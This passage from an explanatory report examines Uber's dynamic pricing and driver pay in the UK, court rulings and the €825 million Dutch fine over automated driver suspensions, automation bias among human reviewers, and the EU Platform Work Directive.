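| £5 | −5% | −£0.25 |
| £10 | 26% | £2.60 |
| £15 | 29% | £4.35 |
| £25 | 35% | £8.75 |
| £45 | 40% | £18.00 |

The mean of the five percentages is 25%, and the median is 29%. But Uber keeps £33.45 of the £100 that passengers pay, because it takes its largest shares from the most expensive trips. The real records followed the same pattern. Drivers also earned less per minute on trips with higher fares.

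Binns and colleagues also calculated how much Uber kept per hour of driving after paying the driver. This rose by 38%, from £8.47 in roughly the two years before February 2022 to £11.70 after dynamic pricing began. They do not describe these figures as adjusted for inflation, and British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods, so the real increase may be closer to 14%.

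In December 2024 Uber began showing each driver the average share of their fares it took each week. This average doesn't show which trips Uber took half the fare from. Uber also adjusts the weekly figure for passenger discounts and charges such as road tolls, so drivers can't compare it directly with the audit's figures.

### Pay, waiting and predictability

Hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping the passenger off. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and available, and the Supreme Court upheld that definition in 2021. The table shows average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, before deducting fuel, insurance and other costs.

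| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time counted | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Waiting time left out | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall disappears under Uber's definition because drivers were waiting longer. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. Drivers at the workshop blamed the longer waits on a recruitment drive. Each extra driver can lengthen the wait for the others, and it costs Uber almost nothing to add one. The 258 drivers' records can't confirm this explanation because they don't show how many other drivers were logged in.

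The averages also mix long-standing drivers with newcomers, who tended to earn more. Binns and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before the change and the year after it. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. A driver whose hourly earnings fell couldn't have learned from his own data whether he had chosen bad hours or whether most other drivers were earning less too.

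Drivers also said that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tried to predict pay in another year. The models used more than 60 facts about each trip, such as distance, time of day and whether it involved an airport. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means worse than that. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues concluded that what drivers had learned over the years about which trips paid well might no longer help them.

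This is weaker evidence than the figures on Uber's share. A score of −54 is so low that something other than pay may have changed too, such as the meaning of a column in the data. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, which would be odd if the old patterns had vanished. A model trained on trips from 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could probably relearn the patterns if Uber stopped changing its pricing.

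The audit has other limits. Its 258 drivers are a small share of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and all of them had signed up with a campaigning organisation, perhaps because they had already had trouble with Uber. It also can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay, since demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. The variation in Uber's share is easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because under the old system Uber took the same share on every trip.

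Uber told TaxiPoint, a taxi trade news site, that it did not recognise the figures and that its UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March that year. That is about £10,000 each if Uber has 100,000 drivers, but nobody can work out from the total how many hours they worked or how Uber split the fares. Uber has records of every trip and could settle the matter by publishing how its share of fares varies.

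### What it takes to pool access requests

Pooled requests have an important advantage over test accounts and screenshots because the data come from the company's own systems. The data contain what Uber recorded about its drivers, but not the formula that set their pay. Binns and colleagues warn other researchers that getting companies to respond often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

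The Dutch data protection authority, which oversees Uber for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, has confirmed part of this. In 2023 it fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to get their data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*.

Companies can also argue that a campaign is misusing a right intended for individuals. Uber argued this against a group of mostly British drivers supported by Worker Info Exchange and a drivers' union. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the argument and ordered Uber to explain how its software used drivers' data to allocate trips and set pay. The EU's proposal to let organisations refuse access requests they consider abusive could reopen this question, depending on how the final text defines abuse.

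### A review that was little more than symbolic

On the same day, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its software had only flagged them, and that employees on a risk team in Kraków had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, so the drivers had no right to an explanation of an automated decision.

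The appeal court asked what the employees had contributed. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and the drivers had not had a chance to give their side in person. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions.

In October 2023 another Dutch court found that Uber had still not properly explained its automated decisions about drivers. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for the delay. Uber responded that specially trained staff had reviewed the accounts and that the court had confirmed that its "human teams" carried out the review (TechCrunch, 2023). The appeal court had objected that Uber could not show that the reviewers decided anything, though a person may well have opened every file.

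### The €825 million fine

In the French drivers' case, the regulator found that no person had been involved in some of the decisions. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained in 2020 on behalf of 171 drivers, by the European Data Protection Board's count. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped the drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work. The Dutch authority began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

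On 21 August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for events between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, software acting alone had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings.

The authority reasoned that a driver whose account stops working loses all income from Uber immediately, so the decision affects them significantly, and Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids leaving such decisions to software alone. PPC Land (2026) quoted the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

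A human reviewer could have changed the outcome in some of these cases. Uber's software looked for unnecessary detours that raised the fare as one sign of fraud. But a driver might have taken a longer route because police had closed a road or the passenger had asked to stop at a cash machine, and a reviewer could have found this out by asking.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports the weaker claim that Uber "no longer" deactivates drivers permanently by software alone. Only the first claim contradicts the authority, which says that Uber did this in the past. Neither side had published the full decision when the fine was announced, according to The Next Web's *Uber is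 fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, so outsiders could not check the evidence.

Uber also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That is about one in a thousand, based on the roughly 120,000 people who drove for Uber in Europe at the time of an earlier set of violations, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. The figure of 126 covers one year out of five and leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud, whose number neither Uber nor the authority has published. Dividing the fine by 126 gives €6.5 million per driver, which therefore overstates the fine per person affected. The authority also based the fine on Uber's size, and it came to about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, when the legal maximum was 4%.

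Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision by 8 October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The company is also contesting the €10 million fine and another of €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States. Both fines came from the same French complaint. The new fine may well be reduced. PPC Land cites an analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

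The fine has done little for the drivers who complained. The money would go to the Dutch state, not to a driver who lost a weekend's earnings in 2018. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for compensation. Current drivers are better off, since the authority says Uber has stopped the violations. But Uber says it dropped the policies years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). If so, the fine came too late to cause the change, though the investigation may have contributed to it.

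### Why reviewers agree with machines

Under the Dutch authority's draft guidance, reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must do so when a case calls for it. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies state in a public register how much authority their reviewers have and what training they have received.

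Training and authority may not be enough to stop reviewers from following a wrong automated suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The radiologists were qualified to read the scans and free to disagree with the suggestions. The least experienced assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

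A study of real decisions is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the Allegheny child welfare tool from the first section, which for a time gave staff some wrong scores because of a technical fault. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

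The difference may be because the Allegheny staff had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records, while the radiologists were looking at the same scan that the AI had supposedly assessed. If so, a second look at a driver's GPS trace will add little, and a platform should ask the driver what happened before anyone decides.

Reviewers at a platform also have lopsided incentives. If an employee clears a driver who later turns out to be cheating passengers, the employee may be blamed. If the employee suspends an honest driver, the driver suffers most of the harm, and the employee may never hear about it.

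The rate at which reviewers overrule the software doesn't show whether they are thinking for themselves. If they reverse 1% of suspensions, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions with little thought. A platform could test this as the radiology researchers did. It could mix in old cases in which it knows the driver was innocent, mark them as suspected fraud, and count how many the reviewers clear.

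### Staffing a thousand reviews a day

Suppose a platform's software proposes 1,000 suspensions a day, or 365,000 a year, and that each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year and costs €40 an hour.

| What the reviewer does | Minutes per case | Reviewers needed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the software's reason and confirms it | 2 | 8 | €0.5 million |
| Checks the route, messages and earlier trips | 20 | 76 | €4.9 million |
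| Also asks the driver and considers the answer | 60 | 228 | €14.6 million |

The most thorough review costs €40 per suspension. Uber's fine would pay for 56 years of it, though Uber's actual number of fraud suspensions could be much higher or lower than 1,000 a day. Spending an hour on each of the 126 drivers who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 would have taken one person a little over three weeks. Uber gave the figure of 126 to show that the fine was too large, but it also means that having a person decide these cases would have cost almost nothing.

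More reviewers don't guarantee better decisions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposed suspensions are mistakes. If the reviewers caught wrong flags as often as the least experienced radiologists caught wrong suggestions, they would clear 20 of the innocent drivers and suspend the other 80. At the most experienced radiologists' rate, they would suspend 54. Checking a driver's trip is a different task from reading a scan, so the real rate could be better or worse, but a platform should measure it before hiring 228 people.

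The platform also has to decide what happens while a driver waits for a review. A review team large enough for an average day will fall behind on a Saturday night with 2,000 flags. Some honest drivers will lose their best earnings of the week if the platform suspends everyone who is flagged, but some dangerous ones will keep driving if it waits, so the sensible choice depends on the accusation. A passenger who paid too much because of a detour can get a refund on Monday, so the driver can keep working until the review. If a passenger reports an assault, the platform should suspend the driver at once, review the case within hours and pay the driver for the lost time if the report was wrong.

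### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since written stricter rules for this kind of work. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. It also gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, so a platform still owes an explanation when human reviewers, such as Uber's team in Kraków, were involved.

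When a platform suspends a worker, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also lists a right to information about the automated systems.

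The directive also addresses some of the pressure on reviewers by requiring platforms to have enough staff with the training and authority to overrule the software, and by protecting those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems affect working conditions, and they must involve workers' representatives. This evaluation could cover the whole workforce, whereas the British drivers had to piece together their audit from 258 people's files.

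Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. They reported that about half of the others were debating legislation (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász lists with these three (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). France, where the 171 drivers had complained six years earlier, was still drafting its law.
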